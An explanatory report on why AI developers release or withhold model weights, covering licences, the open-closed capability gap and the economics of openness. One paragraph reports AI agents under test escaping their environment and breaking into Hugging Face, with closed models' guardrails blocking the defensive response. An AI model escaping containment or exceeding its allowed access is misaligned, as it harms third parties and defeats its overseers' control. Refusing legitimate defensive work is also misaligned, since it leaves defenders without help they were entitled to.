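# Why AI developers release or withhold model weights and research

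## What can an AI developer release, and who releases what today?

Some developers of large AI models let anyone download a finished model and publish long accounts of how they trained it. Others keep the model on their own computers, sell access to it and disclose little about how they made it. Both practices exist among the makers of frontier models (models at or near the highest general capability of their time), and several companies have switched from one to the other. A developer can also release some parts of a model and withhold the rest.

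### The parts of a model

A language model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose its structure, then write code that feeds it text, images and software, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Later the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program can mark as solved or failed. Anyone who has the final weights and a fairly short program that describes the structure can run the model.

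A developer can release a model's weights and the training data and code used to produce them. It can also describe its method, including which data it used and in what proportions, which training stages it ran and in what order, and what it tried and dropped. Developers who describe their method usually do so in a technical report, which no journal reviews and which can be as vague as the company likes. They may also publish evaluation results, which are the model's scores on tests of ability and safety.

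A developer can also release none of this and instead offer an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. OpenAI sells its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, through an API and ChatGPT. The API costs $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

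In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide the system into more parts, adding computing hardware, the standing instructions a company gives its model (the system prompt), records of how people use the model, and the people who build it. They argue that each part can be open to a different degree, and that each degree has its own drawbacks and benefits. They criticize policymakers for treating openness as a single yes-or-no choice and focusing almost entirely on weights. The criticism is fair, but weights do deserve special attention because they are the part that lets outsiders use the model without relying on the developer.

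### What weights allow that an API does not

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading closed models in the defence, but the models' guardrails blocked the work, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. They then used GLM, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) also reports that the Chinese model helped to determine the extent of the break-in when closed American models could not.

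An API request passes through the provider's filters. The provider can refuse it, log it, close the account or retire the model. Someone with the weights can run the model on hardware they choose, without sending requests through the provider, and can keep using the same version for years. They can also train it further on private data, and further training can weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

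Some protection is trained into a model's weights and released with them. Mistral, the French developer, reports that its Large 4 model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports the company's warning that the filters around its API do not transfer automatically with the weights, so anyone who hosts the model has to build their own.

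A developer cannot recall model weights once other people have copies. If a flaw turns up in a model behind an API, the company can quickly fix it for every customer. After releasing the weights, the developer can delete the download page or put a stricter licence on the next version, but neither step affects existing copies. Precautions therefore have to come before release. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI left cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the released model solves 81% of the problems in a hard security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. These are the company's own figures, and they suggest that the precaution only modestly reduced the model's cybersecurity ability.

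People who can download a model's weights may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even compressed to half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes, far more than any home graphics card can hold, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Meta's smaller Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). For most users of the largest models, openness therefore means being able to choose among several companies that host them.

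### Steps from closed to open source

The most closed way to release a model is to choose its customers one by one. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small vetted group in November 2026. The ordinary closed model is available to any paying customer through an API. Releasing the weights under a licence that limits their use is more open, and releasing them under a licence with almost no conditions is more open still. Open source in the strict sense goes further than either.

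The strict definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since the 1990s. Its separate definition for AI, published in 2024, requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* explains that this takes code, data and suitable licensing as well as weights. To meet the data requirement, a developer must describe the training material well enough for a competent outsider to build a comparable system, but need not release the datasets themselves. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, defended this compromise on the ground that sharing full datasets can be hard in practice.

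Well-known releases fail even this softened test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Mozilla's page is slightly confusing, because the ten points printed beside this finding come from the older software definition, which has no data clause. The finding also covers only the models Mozilla selected, not the whole field. A Swiss public consortium, which Mozilla praises, released a national model with its weights, data and training code. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, does the same with its OLMo models, which appear in the OSAI Index, a European project that scores models on their documentation, data and licences. Full openness is therefore possible, but the developers who practise it are not at the frontier.

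People who have a model's weights hardly need its training data to run it. But the missing data makes the model much harder to judge, because outsiders can't check whether test questions leaked into training. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) adds that the original developer's choices become everyone's defaults, and that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face.

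### Licences

A licence states what a downloader may do. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from ordinary software, allow nearly everything, including resale. *open source ai discovery*, a study of a sample of published models, found that 28% had one of these two licences and 58% had an "unknown" licence, which leaves users unsure what they may do. Leading developers increasingly write their own licences.

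Three large releases of autumn 2026 came with limits on commercial use. Meta lets most people use Muse Spark Open for free, but a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot asks for an agreement from companies that offer Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and bill more than $20 million a year. It also requires very large products to display the model's name, Metro Libre reports. Mistral requires a commercial licence from anyone who offers Large 4 as a service, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. Its previous flagship was released under Apache 2.0, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

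All three limits apply to companies that would host the model in competition with its maker. They barely affect a hospital or a bank that runs the model for itself. They still fail the open-source test on a plain reading, since two of its ten points forbid discrimination against groups and against fields of endeavour.

Open-source licences have an uncertain legal basis when applied to model weights, because they depend on copyright and, as RedMonk notes, it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. The Linux Foundation wrote a licence for models, OpenMDW, and submitted it to the Open Source Initiative for approval in August 2026. RedMonk thought the outcome was doubtful.

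### Who releases what in December 2026

The table is based on each developer's newest release. "Restricted" means a licence with commercial limits like those above. The last column involves the most judgement because it describes a developer's publishing habits rather than a single file.

| Developer | Flagship weights | Smaller or older models' weights | Detail of method published |
|---|---|---|---|
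| OpenAI | No (GPT-6.2 Astra) | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Safety and test results; little on training |
| Anthropic | No (Claude Fable 5.2) | None | Safety and test results; little on training |
| Google | No (Gemini 4 Argon) | Gemma series | Little on Gemini; more on Gemma |
| Meta | No (Muse Wonder) | Muse Spark Open, restricted | Model card; full evaluation report promised |
| xAI | No (current Grok) | Grok-1 (2024), Grok-2 (2025) | Little |
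| Mistral | Yes (Large 4), restricted | Yes, several under Apache 2.0 | Model card; technical report promised |
| Nvidia | Yes (Nemotron) | Yes | Technical reports, much of the data and recipe |
| DeepSeek | Yes (V4-Pro) | Yes (V4.1 Flash) | Detailed technical reports |
| Alibaba | Yes (Qwen 3.8-Max), restricted | Yes (27 billion weights), Apache 2.0 | Technical reports, without the data |
| Moonshot AI | Yes (Kimi K3.1 Pro), restricted | Earlier K2 and K3 | Model cards and some technical reports |
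| Z.ai | Yes (GLM-5.3) | Yes | Technical reports, without the data |
| Ai2 | Yes (OLMo), below the frontier | Yes | Data, code and method |

Several entries in the table are recent. Moonshot posted its weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Mistral released Large 4 on 29 October, with a detailed technical report to follow (Cornelißen, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). Meta, which has changed course more than once, released Muse Spark Open in October but means to keep the stronger Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Nvidia plans to enlarge its Nemotron family, and Amazon, which is not in the table, has just shown its first open-weight model (UA.News, *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, 2026).

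The first and last columns of the table show that developers that release weights are not always open about their methods. Mistral releases its best model before explaining how it made it, and Google has written more about its small open models than about its flagship. The American companies that sell the strongest models withhold those models' weights. The Chinese developers in the table release theirs, though a pending Chinese government proposal on exports could change that.

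### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-closed gap is the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. The most cited estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and is based on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model. The index uses a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can place models on one scale even if they have few tests in common.

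The gap between the best closed and best open models can be measured in points, as the difference between their scores on a given day, or in months, as the time an open model takes to match a score first reached by a closed one. Mozilla gives Epoch's averages in September 2026 as 8 points and about four months. On 1 September the difference was only five points. The gap in points shrinks when a strong open model appears and grows again with the next closed one, so a single day's figure is a poor guide to the typical gap.

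Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It used a different measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate, which the evaluation group METR measures. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models do. Mozilla also found that open models double theirs faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would close in roughly eleven months, which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's remark that the gap resets every release cycle. Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction, and the two growth rates are probably its weakest part.

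Other estimates of the lag vary more widely. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. A 2024 Epoch report, cited by Nobel and colleagues, found lags of 5 to 22 months on individual benchmarks. RedMonk instead estimates when open models became good enough for serious work, a level it says closed models reached in November 2025. It dates this to April or summer 2026, depending on the definition, a lag of five to eight months.

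Much of the variation comes from the choice of test and the date. In the first edition of Mozilla's report, the best closed model scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and the best open model scored 67.9% (Carey 2026, *Mozilla Report*). By September the scores were 88.8% and 88.3%, because Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in between. Most of the scores in that comparison came from the developers themselves, which is a reason for caution.

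The gap between the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and closed models varies by test. IT之家 reproduces results in which it scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On a scientific counterpart of that test, it scored 38.1, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Agent Arena, which uses more than 17,500 real working sessions instead of a fixed set of questions, ranked it first among open models and thirteenth overall.

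The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its API 12 days before it released the weights, and the gap for Mistral's Large 4 was 23 days. RedMonk found that the wait for American models has often been 100 days or more. A lag measured to the announcement is shorter than one measured to the release of the weights, and only the second reflects when users could download the model.

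## How can a company gain by giving away a model it paid to train?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell the same model. The venture firm Foundation Capital argues in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that companies that host the model or build applications on it earn the profits from doing so, while the developer gets goodwill. Foundation Capital has a stake in the debate because it backs startups that want cheap models, but its account of the loss is accurate. The article also explains why some companies accept that loss. A few labs sell the model itself. For other companies, a model is a cost or an ingredient, so they do better when models are cheap.

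### Cheaper complements

A product's complements are things people buy along with it, as they buy hotel rooms with flights. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go and the hotels can charge more. In his blog post *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that a company should try to push the price of its complements down to the level it would reach if many sellers of identical goods competed. IBM published the technical details of its first PC so that other firms would make memory cards for it, and cheap cards helped sell PCs. Microsoft avoided giving IBM exclusive rights to its operating system so that it could also license the system to the hundreds of other firms that had copied IBM's PC. PCs became cheap, and each new one needed a copy of the operating system. Spolsky thought the same motive lay behind most corporate spending on open-source software. IBM,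 for instance, was moving into consulting, and free business software left clients with more to spend on consultants.

Nvidia is the clearest case in AI. It sells chips, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that it benefits from every additional model that creates demand for them. Closed models run on chips too, but Foundation Capital gives a reason for Nvidia to favour open ones. If two or three labs ran most of the world's AI, they would be dominant buyers of chips and could bargain with Nvidia. With open weights, thousands of companies can run strong models and buy hardware to do so.

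Nvidia publicly defends open models on security grounds. In July 2026, days after an industry letter supporting open weights, it launched an alliance to promote open models, arguing that defenders need AI they can inspect and run themselves. Nvidia may well believe this, but it would profit from open models even if the argument were wrong. It also trains its own, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of how widely people use open models, put adoption of Nemotron 3 Super at roughly 17 to 20 times the target for models of its size.

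Alibaba's cloud computing business complements its Qwen models. The company gives away many of these models and sells managed access to them through its cloud service, as Jamison and Yu (2026) describe in *Competing for the Future of AI*. A customer who comes for Qwen may also rent storage and databases.

Meta makes its money from advertising, so it gains less directly from giving away models. Releasing Llama, its earlier family of open-weight models, for free did not itself sell ads. The gain had to come from better or cheaper AI in Meta's own apps, helped by the tools that outsiders built around its models. In 2024 the company could say that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", but it has since opened a paid service for developers and kept its best model closed.

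The strategy can also backfire. Spolsky's example was Sun, which made its money on computers and gave away software to make them more attractive. But Sun also promoted Java, a language whose programs run on any maker's machine, which made it easier for customers to buy other companies' computers. A cloud company that releases weights takes a similar risk, because competing clouds can host the model the next day. The commercial limits in the latest licences from Meta, Moonshot and Mistral reduce this risk by reserving the hosting business, or a share of it, for the developer.

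### When release pays

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Lerner and Tirole studied four open-source projects, including the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, and the companies around them. They argued that a company should release software it could have sold when it expects the release to raise its profit on a complementary product by more than it would have made from selling the software. They expected the temptation to release to be strongest for a company that is too small to compete in the original market or is falling behind the market leader.

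The gains and losses from releasing a model can be close, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company that also runs a cloud business has spent $100 million training a model. If it keeps the weights, its API earns $120 million in profit over the model's useful life. If it releases them, other hosts undercut it and the API earns only $30 million, a loss of $90 million. But the release also attracts customers, which raises cloud sales by 15%. If 30 cents of every extra dollar is profit, the extra cloud profit equals 4.5% of cloud sales before the release.

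| Cloud sales (invented) | Extra cloud profit | API profit lost | Net effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | $81 million | $90 million | −$9 million |
| $2.0 billion | $90 million | $90 million | 0 |
| $2.2 billion | $99 million | $90 million | +$9 million |

A 10% difference in the size of the cloud business can reverse the decision, and so can a small error in the estimated sales increase. If release raised sales by 13% instead of 15%, the company with $2.2 billion in cloud sales would lose about $4 million by releasing. Outsiders cannot observe that percentage, and the company can only guess at it, because it never sees the sales it would have made without the release. Two sensible companies in almost the same position could easily choose differently.

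The same calculation illustrates Lerner and Tirole's point about laggards. If a better rival had already cut into the API business, so that releasing the model cost only $45 million, cloud sales of $1 billion would be enough to justify the release.

The table omits the $100 million spent on training because the company has spent it either way. Training cost matters again when the company decides whether to train a successor. With $2.2 billion in cloud sales, the open model brings in a total of $129 million and the closed one $120 million. If the next model costs $150 million to train, neither amount covers it, so the company needs a gain that lasts longer than one model.

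Lerner and Tirole also drew on the economics of innovation to argue that a company that pays for a free complement captures only part of the benefit, while others get the rest without paying. They therefore expected corporate subsidies for open-source software to stay small unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium. Nvidia has less of this problem because it receives so much of the spending on AI hardware, whoever trains the model. Other companies need some reason to want the popular free model to be their own. Alibaba's cloud, for example, can host DeepSeek's models for free, without Alibaba training any itself.

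### Adoption and lock-in

One reason a company can gain is that users tend to stay with what they know. Lerner and Tirole described an "alumni effect": schools and universities teach with free software, so programmers arrive at work familiar with it. Developers who build on a family of models likewise adapt their instructions, tests and tuning to how those models behave, so moving to the next model in the family is less work than switching to a different one. Jamison and Yu cite Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that Meta opened Llama mainly to gain market share and build a community of developers around it.

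*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) found that developers often kept using a closed model even when an open one performed better and cost less. Nagle lists several likely causes, including the work of switching, trust in established brands, and contractual assurances that open alternatives may lack. Spolsky had noticed the same reluctance with free browsers. He preferred Mozilla's features but didn't switch because one keyboard shortcut was different. A newcomer that gives its model away is trying to overcome this reluctance, but making the model free may not be enough.

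Releasing a model's weights makes it harder to charge its users later, because they can get the identical model from another host if the developer raises its API price. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times on 16 August 2026, and calls this the first rise in an open model's list price. DeepSeek's customers could keep using the same model through another supplier, whereas a closed developer's customers would have to switch models to avoid a similar increase. A developer of open models can therefore charge mainly for its next version, by keeping it closed or tightening the licence. Mistral's move from Apache 2.0 to a restricted licence for Large 4 fits that pattern, though the company may have had other reasons.

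### Outside improvements and recruitment

Open-source software companies also hope that outsiders will work on their code for free. Lerner and Tirole found that this works best when a project divides into small parts that strangers can work on separately. Linux began as a few tens of thousands of lines of code, and its author pointed out how much was left to do. Even in successful projects, a minority does most of the work. One analysis they cite covered 25 million lines of open-source code and nearly 13,000 contributors. More than three quarters of them had contributed only once, and the top tenth had written 72% of the code. When Netscape published part of its browser's code in 1998, it received about two dozen postings from outside developers in the first year, largely because the parts of the program were too entangled to work on separately with ease.

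Weights are even more entangled. Volunteers can't rewrite one section of them, since a single skill may depend on numbers spread across the whole file. Outsiders can train the model further, but this produces separate versions that the original developer has no ready way to merge into its own. One programmer could write the first version of Linux, but a frontier model needs nearly all of its money before anyone can use it, and volunteers can't share that cost. Foundation Capital estimates that even $1 billion a year per project would not fund a race to the absolute frontier.

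According to Jamison and Yu, a developer of open models can use outsiders' work to improve its next model. Outsiders publish datasets and recipes for further training, and they find faults and security weaknesses, sometimes faster than the developer's own staff. The benefit is limited because rivals can read the same recipes and because the developer sees very little of what people do with a downloaded model. A company that wants usage data therefore has a reason to keep its users on its own servers.

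Openness may also help a company recruit. Companies such as IBM hired programmers known for their work on Apache, and the founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had shown their talent in open-source work. Lerner and Tirole also noted that rivals can poach visible employees. Apple stopped crediting its key programmers partly for that reason. But visibility also attracts good people and motivates existing staff. For AI developers, this seems a better argument for publishing research than for releasing weights, because papers list their authors and weights don't show who did what.

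### Weakening rivals who charge

A free model also lowers the price that competitors can charge. Axios expects AI to become more like a commodity if open models win, with thinner margins for OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that uses a lot of AI gains from lower prices even if it sells no AI itself. It is also less likely to depend on a single supplier. Spolsky explained AOL's spending on the Netscape browser this way. Microsoft's browser was already free, but a browser monopoly could have let Microsoft raise the cost of using the web by other means, such as a higher price for Windows.

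Nagle's estimates suggest that open models did modest damage to closed rivals in 2025. He calculated that users would have to spend between $350 million and $1.23 billion more each year if open models disappeared. He also estimated that users could have saved $24.8 billion by switching to open models. That was about 70% of all spending on running language models, which implies total spending of about $35 billion. By these estimates, open models were saving customers between 1% and 3.5% of the total. Open models have grown a lot since then, so the effect is probably larger now.

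### How much of the gain comes later?

Jamison and Yu, two economists at the University of Florida, tried to separate the quick returns to openness from the slow ones. They studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They collected the monthly number of developers building on each model from Hugging Face, and its size, API price and benchmark score from Artificial Analysis, which compares models. They also gave each model an openness score between 0 and 1, averaging marks for its weights, licence, data, architecture, and how easily outsiders could adapt and run it. One small Llama model scored 0.92 and the original DeepSeek-R1 0.42.

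Their economic model has two stages. Owners choose how open to make each model, and developers then choose which one to build on, weighing quality, price and openness. The sequence repeats with each generation, and this equation connects one generation to the next:

quality of next model = 0.51 × quality now + 0.0005 × number of developers building on the current model + 0.034 × logarithm of the next model's size

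(The full version also has a term for each owner and one for chance.) The 0.0005 is the spillover, the benefit the owner gets from other people's work. A hundred more developers are associated with a rise of 0.05 in the next model's quality, which is large given that the average score in the sample is a little over 0.2. But the estimate rests on 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual standards. A company whose models are improving quickly for other reasons would also attract developers, so the link may not be wholly causal.

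Openness raised adoption for the typical model, but the effect shrank as models improved. By Jamison and Yu's figures, it disappears at a benchmark score of about 0.43, which only the strongest models in the sample exceeded. They suggest that stronger models need hardware most users don't have, so being able to download them is less useful.

They then assumed that each owner opens its model up to the point where a little more openness costs as much as it brings in:

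cost of a little more openness = φ × extra adoption now + ν × extra quality later

Here φ (phi) is the value to the owner of one more adopter today, and ν (nu) reflects the value of a better model in the next generation. The estimate of φ was small and too imprecise to distinguish reliably from zero, while ν was clearly positive. Short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate cost of openness, a result that Jamison and Yu call preliminary. They attribute the rest to long-term gains from having more developers now, better models later, and more customers after that. Only Alibaba had a clear short-term return. DeepSeek's estimated return was more than half as large as Alibaba's but so uncertain that it could have been zero, and the estimates for Meta and Mistral were close to zero.

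The main weakness is in the cost estimates, because Jamison and Yu did not observe the costs of openness. They set φ at 2.5 and looked for the costs that would make the companies' actual choices the best ones. When they re-estimated φ using those costs, they got 0.03, about one-eightieth of their starting value. They tried repeating the procedure until the two values agreed, but the calculation was unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead changed the size of the costs enormously, though long-term gains still made up the larger share. The method did recover the right values from simulated data, which confirms that it works if their economic model is correct.

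The method assumes that openness is worth its cost, so it tends to attribute whatever short-term adoption can't explain to long-term gain. This could include a founder's convictions, easier recruitment or a wish to hurt a rival, none of which the economic model accounts for separately.

All 95 models in the study have downloadable weights and get full marks for them, so the differences in openness come from licences, documentation and ease of use. The study therefore can't explain why Alibaba releases weights and Anthropic doesn't. It is good evidence that quick returns alone don't explain how open these companies are, but weaker evidence about what does.

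### What open models earn

Usage and revenue figures are a separate check on the short-term return. The Open Source Initiative, citing a Mozilla report, says open models account for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. Mozilla's own announcement of the report gives the same revenue share but puts usage at "roughly a third". The 20% probably comes from Nagle, who found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. His figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter covers just under 1% of the market, according to the underlying paper, Nagle and Yue (2025), *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*.

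With 20% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue going to open models, closed models earned about six times as much per token, which matches the ratio Nagle gives for their average prices. But the 20% is now badly out of date, at least for OpenRouter. In June 2026 the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens there, counting only models he could identify as open or closed. Mozilla's September edition shows that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, a 69% share of tokens would give open models about 27% of the revenue. This estimate is rough because the price ratio has probably changed, but it suggests that the 4% is also too low by now.

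Even the higher figure would not show what developers earn, because revenue from an open model can go to whichever company hosts it. OpenRouter also does not record the chips that Nvidia sells, the storage that Alibaba's customers rent, or the models that companies run on their own machines. A low share of revenue on OpenRouter is therefore weak evidence of whether releasing models is profitable for Nvidia or Alibaba. It matters more for Moonshot and Mistral, which have no large second business to profit from and rely on investors to cover the shortfall.

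### Who controls the complements

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) doubt that newcomers will get much of the profit from AI. They use two ideas from the economics of innovation: appropriability, which is a firm's ability to keep control of the knowledge it creates, and complementary assets, which are the specialised infrastructure and capabilities it needs to enter a market. In AI, complementary assets include large data centres. Established firms can ration these assets, and Azoulay and colleagues expect tight control of them to produce a market with a few dominant firms, as in earlier technological upheavals, and to leave newcomers in subordinate roles.

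They do not make this claim about free weights specifically, but it easily extends to them. Publishing weights removes one barrier to entry but leaves the others in place, and most users of the largest open models still have to rent computing power. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, the most common obstacle to using open models was the cost of infrastructure, named by 27%. The survey also found that 51% of developers had put an open model into production, compared with 63% for closed models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes critics who go further and think that claims of openness entrench the leading firms' power. Foster is also critical of that power, but expects competition between the leading firms to spill over to others.

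The growth of open models on OpenRouter since 2025 is some evidence against Azoulay and colleagues' argument, because developers now send a great deal of work to the newcomers DeepSeek and Moonshot. But the argument was more about market structure and profit than usage, and it is less clear whether these companies keep much of the money.

Azoulay and colleagues also thought the best hope for open-source AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness to compete against the other large firms. Meta seemed to fit that description in 2024, but it now keeps its strongest model closed. Nvidia has the money and the motive to support open models, but closed labs and big cloud companies are among its largest customers. It gains from having many buyers and would lose if the biggest ones stopped buying, which may be why it says the world needs both open and closed models.

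## Do developers open up when behind and close when ahead?

Meta released the weights of its best models while they trailed its rivals' models. In April 2026, when it had nearly caught up, it withheld the weights of its new model. One explanation is that a company's openness depends on how far ahead or behind it is. A company that is behind earns little from its API, so it loses little by releasing a model, and a free model can attract developers and press attention. A leader's customers pay for a better model than they could get elsewhere. If the leader released the weights, those customers could buy access to the same model from the cheapest host.

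The blog post *Open Weight Durability* says that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. It also predicts that a Chinese developer whose models beat Claude or GPT would withhold the weights. Its author accepts that the people who run open labs sincerely favour openness, but suspects that they would release less if withholding paid better. Lerner and Tirole likewise expected laggards to be the most tempted to release software. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a policy adviser, argues in NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* that leaders stay closed because they sell access, customers pay for their lead on the hardest tasks, and publishing the weights would give the product away.

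### A model with an incumbent, a deployer and an entrant

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents an economic model of how open a developer should be. It has three companies and two periods. The incumbent is a developer that already sells an AI model. The deployer builds an application on that model, as the coding tool Cursor does with models from several developers. The entrant is another developer, which releases a rival AI model in the second period. At the start, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and a degree of openness, η (eta). Openness covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, to the extent that they make the AI model easier to adapt.

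In the first period the deployer's cost is:

cost of adapting = c × Q² ÷ (1 + η)

Q is the quality of the finished application. Use is proportional to quality, so Q also measures use. The constant c sets the scale. More openness makes any given quality cheaper to reach, so the deployer builds a better application, people use it more, and the incumbent collects more in fees.

Openness has a cost once the entrant appears. The deployer's staff have learned how the incumbent's model behaves, which makes further work on it cheaper, and k measures how strong this learning is. But the material that the incumbent published also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, for example because the deployer can reuse its testing and data-processing setup. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and open fully, since there is no third period to protect. The deployer therefore stays with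 the incumbent only if

k × (use in the first period) ≥ η

Greater openness raises both sides of this condition because it encourages use but also helps the rival. The incumbent then has three sensible strategies. In "Harvest", it opens fully, charges the high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave. In "Defend", it keeps the high fee and restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. In "Dominate", it charges the low fee so that use and learning grow enough to keep the customer despite substantial openness.

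Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a deployer that earns 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, c = 1 and a maximum openness of 1.5. With those values their formulas give:

| Learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Second-period supplier | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Entrant | 7.81 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.69 | Incumbent | 8.05 |
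| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Incumbent | 9.49 |

As learning gets stronger, the incumbent's best degree of openness drops sharply and then recovers. At k = 0.10, the incumbent could keep its customer at the high fee by cutting openness to 0.14, but its profit would be 6.79 instead of 7.81. At the low fee, it could keep the customer with openness of up to 0.29, but would earn only 5.08. The best strategy changes at k of about 0.19 and again at about 0.24.

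The developer in the Harvest row resembles a follower, since it expects to lose its customers anyway and has no reason to hold anything back. The Dominate row fits the hypothesis poorly, because the developer with the firmest hold on its customer is also very open. Neither row tests the hypothesis directly, because Xu and colleagues assume that the two AI models are equally capable, so nobody is ahead. They also assume that the incumbent still sets the price after it opens up. That may fit a company that publishes good tools around its own service, but once a developer releases its weights, other hosts can undercut it.

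They also ask what happens if a government requires full openness, measuring welfare as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users. The rule changes nothing under Harvest, which is already fully open, and raises welfare under Defend. Under Dominate it stops the incumbent from keeping its customer, so the incumbent no longer has a reason to charge a low fee. At k = 0.26 the incumbent raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Second-period use rises slightly, but total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap is narrow in this illustration, appearing only when k is above roughly 0.257, and the formulas stop applying at 0.267. At k = 0.25 the same rule raises welfare by about 6%. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model.

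A small per-use subsidy to the deployer can also backfire. It can lead an incumbent that was charging the low fee to switch to the high one and publish less, with the fee rising by more than the subsidy. If the incumbent and the deployer merge, the combined company opens fully because it has no customer to lose. Users may still be worse off when learning is weak, because the application can no longer move to an entrant that is cheaper to adapt.

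### Was Meta ahead when it closed?

Meta launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023. According to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), Llama gave Meta influence over the AI ecosystem, while rivals earned more by selling access. The last of the family, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 and disappointed. Its two versions scored 18 and 13 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

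Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's reorganised AI division, scored 52 in April 2026, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a Meta executive conceded gaps in ability between Spark and the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. So Meta was not ahead when it withheld Spark's weights, but it had jumped from far behind to fourth place, and no open-weight model then scored as high as Spark.

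That advantage lasted about two weeks. By the end of April, DeepSeek V4 Pro had also reached 52, and two other Chinese open models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, had reached 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

Meta had no API income to protect at that point either. Spark ran inside Meta's own apps, and only selected partners could try the API, an arrangement that Fortune (2026) called even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta introduced cheap paid access for developers in July with Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Mark Zuckerberg complained of other labs' "very high margins", and notes that Meta, like Google, can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) puts that version level with GLM-5.2, an open model, and nine points behind the leader. If its rank alone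 had guided the decision, Meta would have released the weights then, but it kept them closed.

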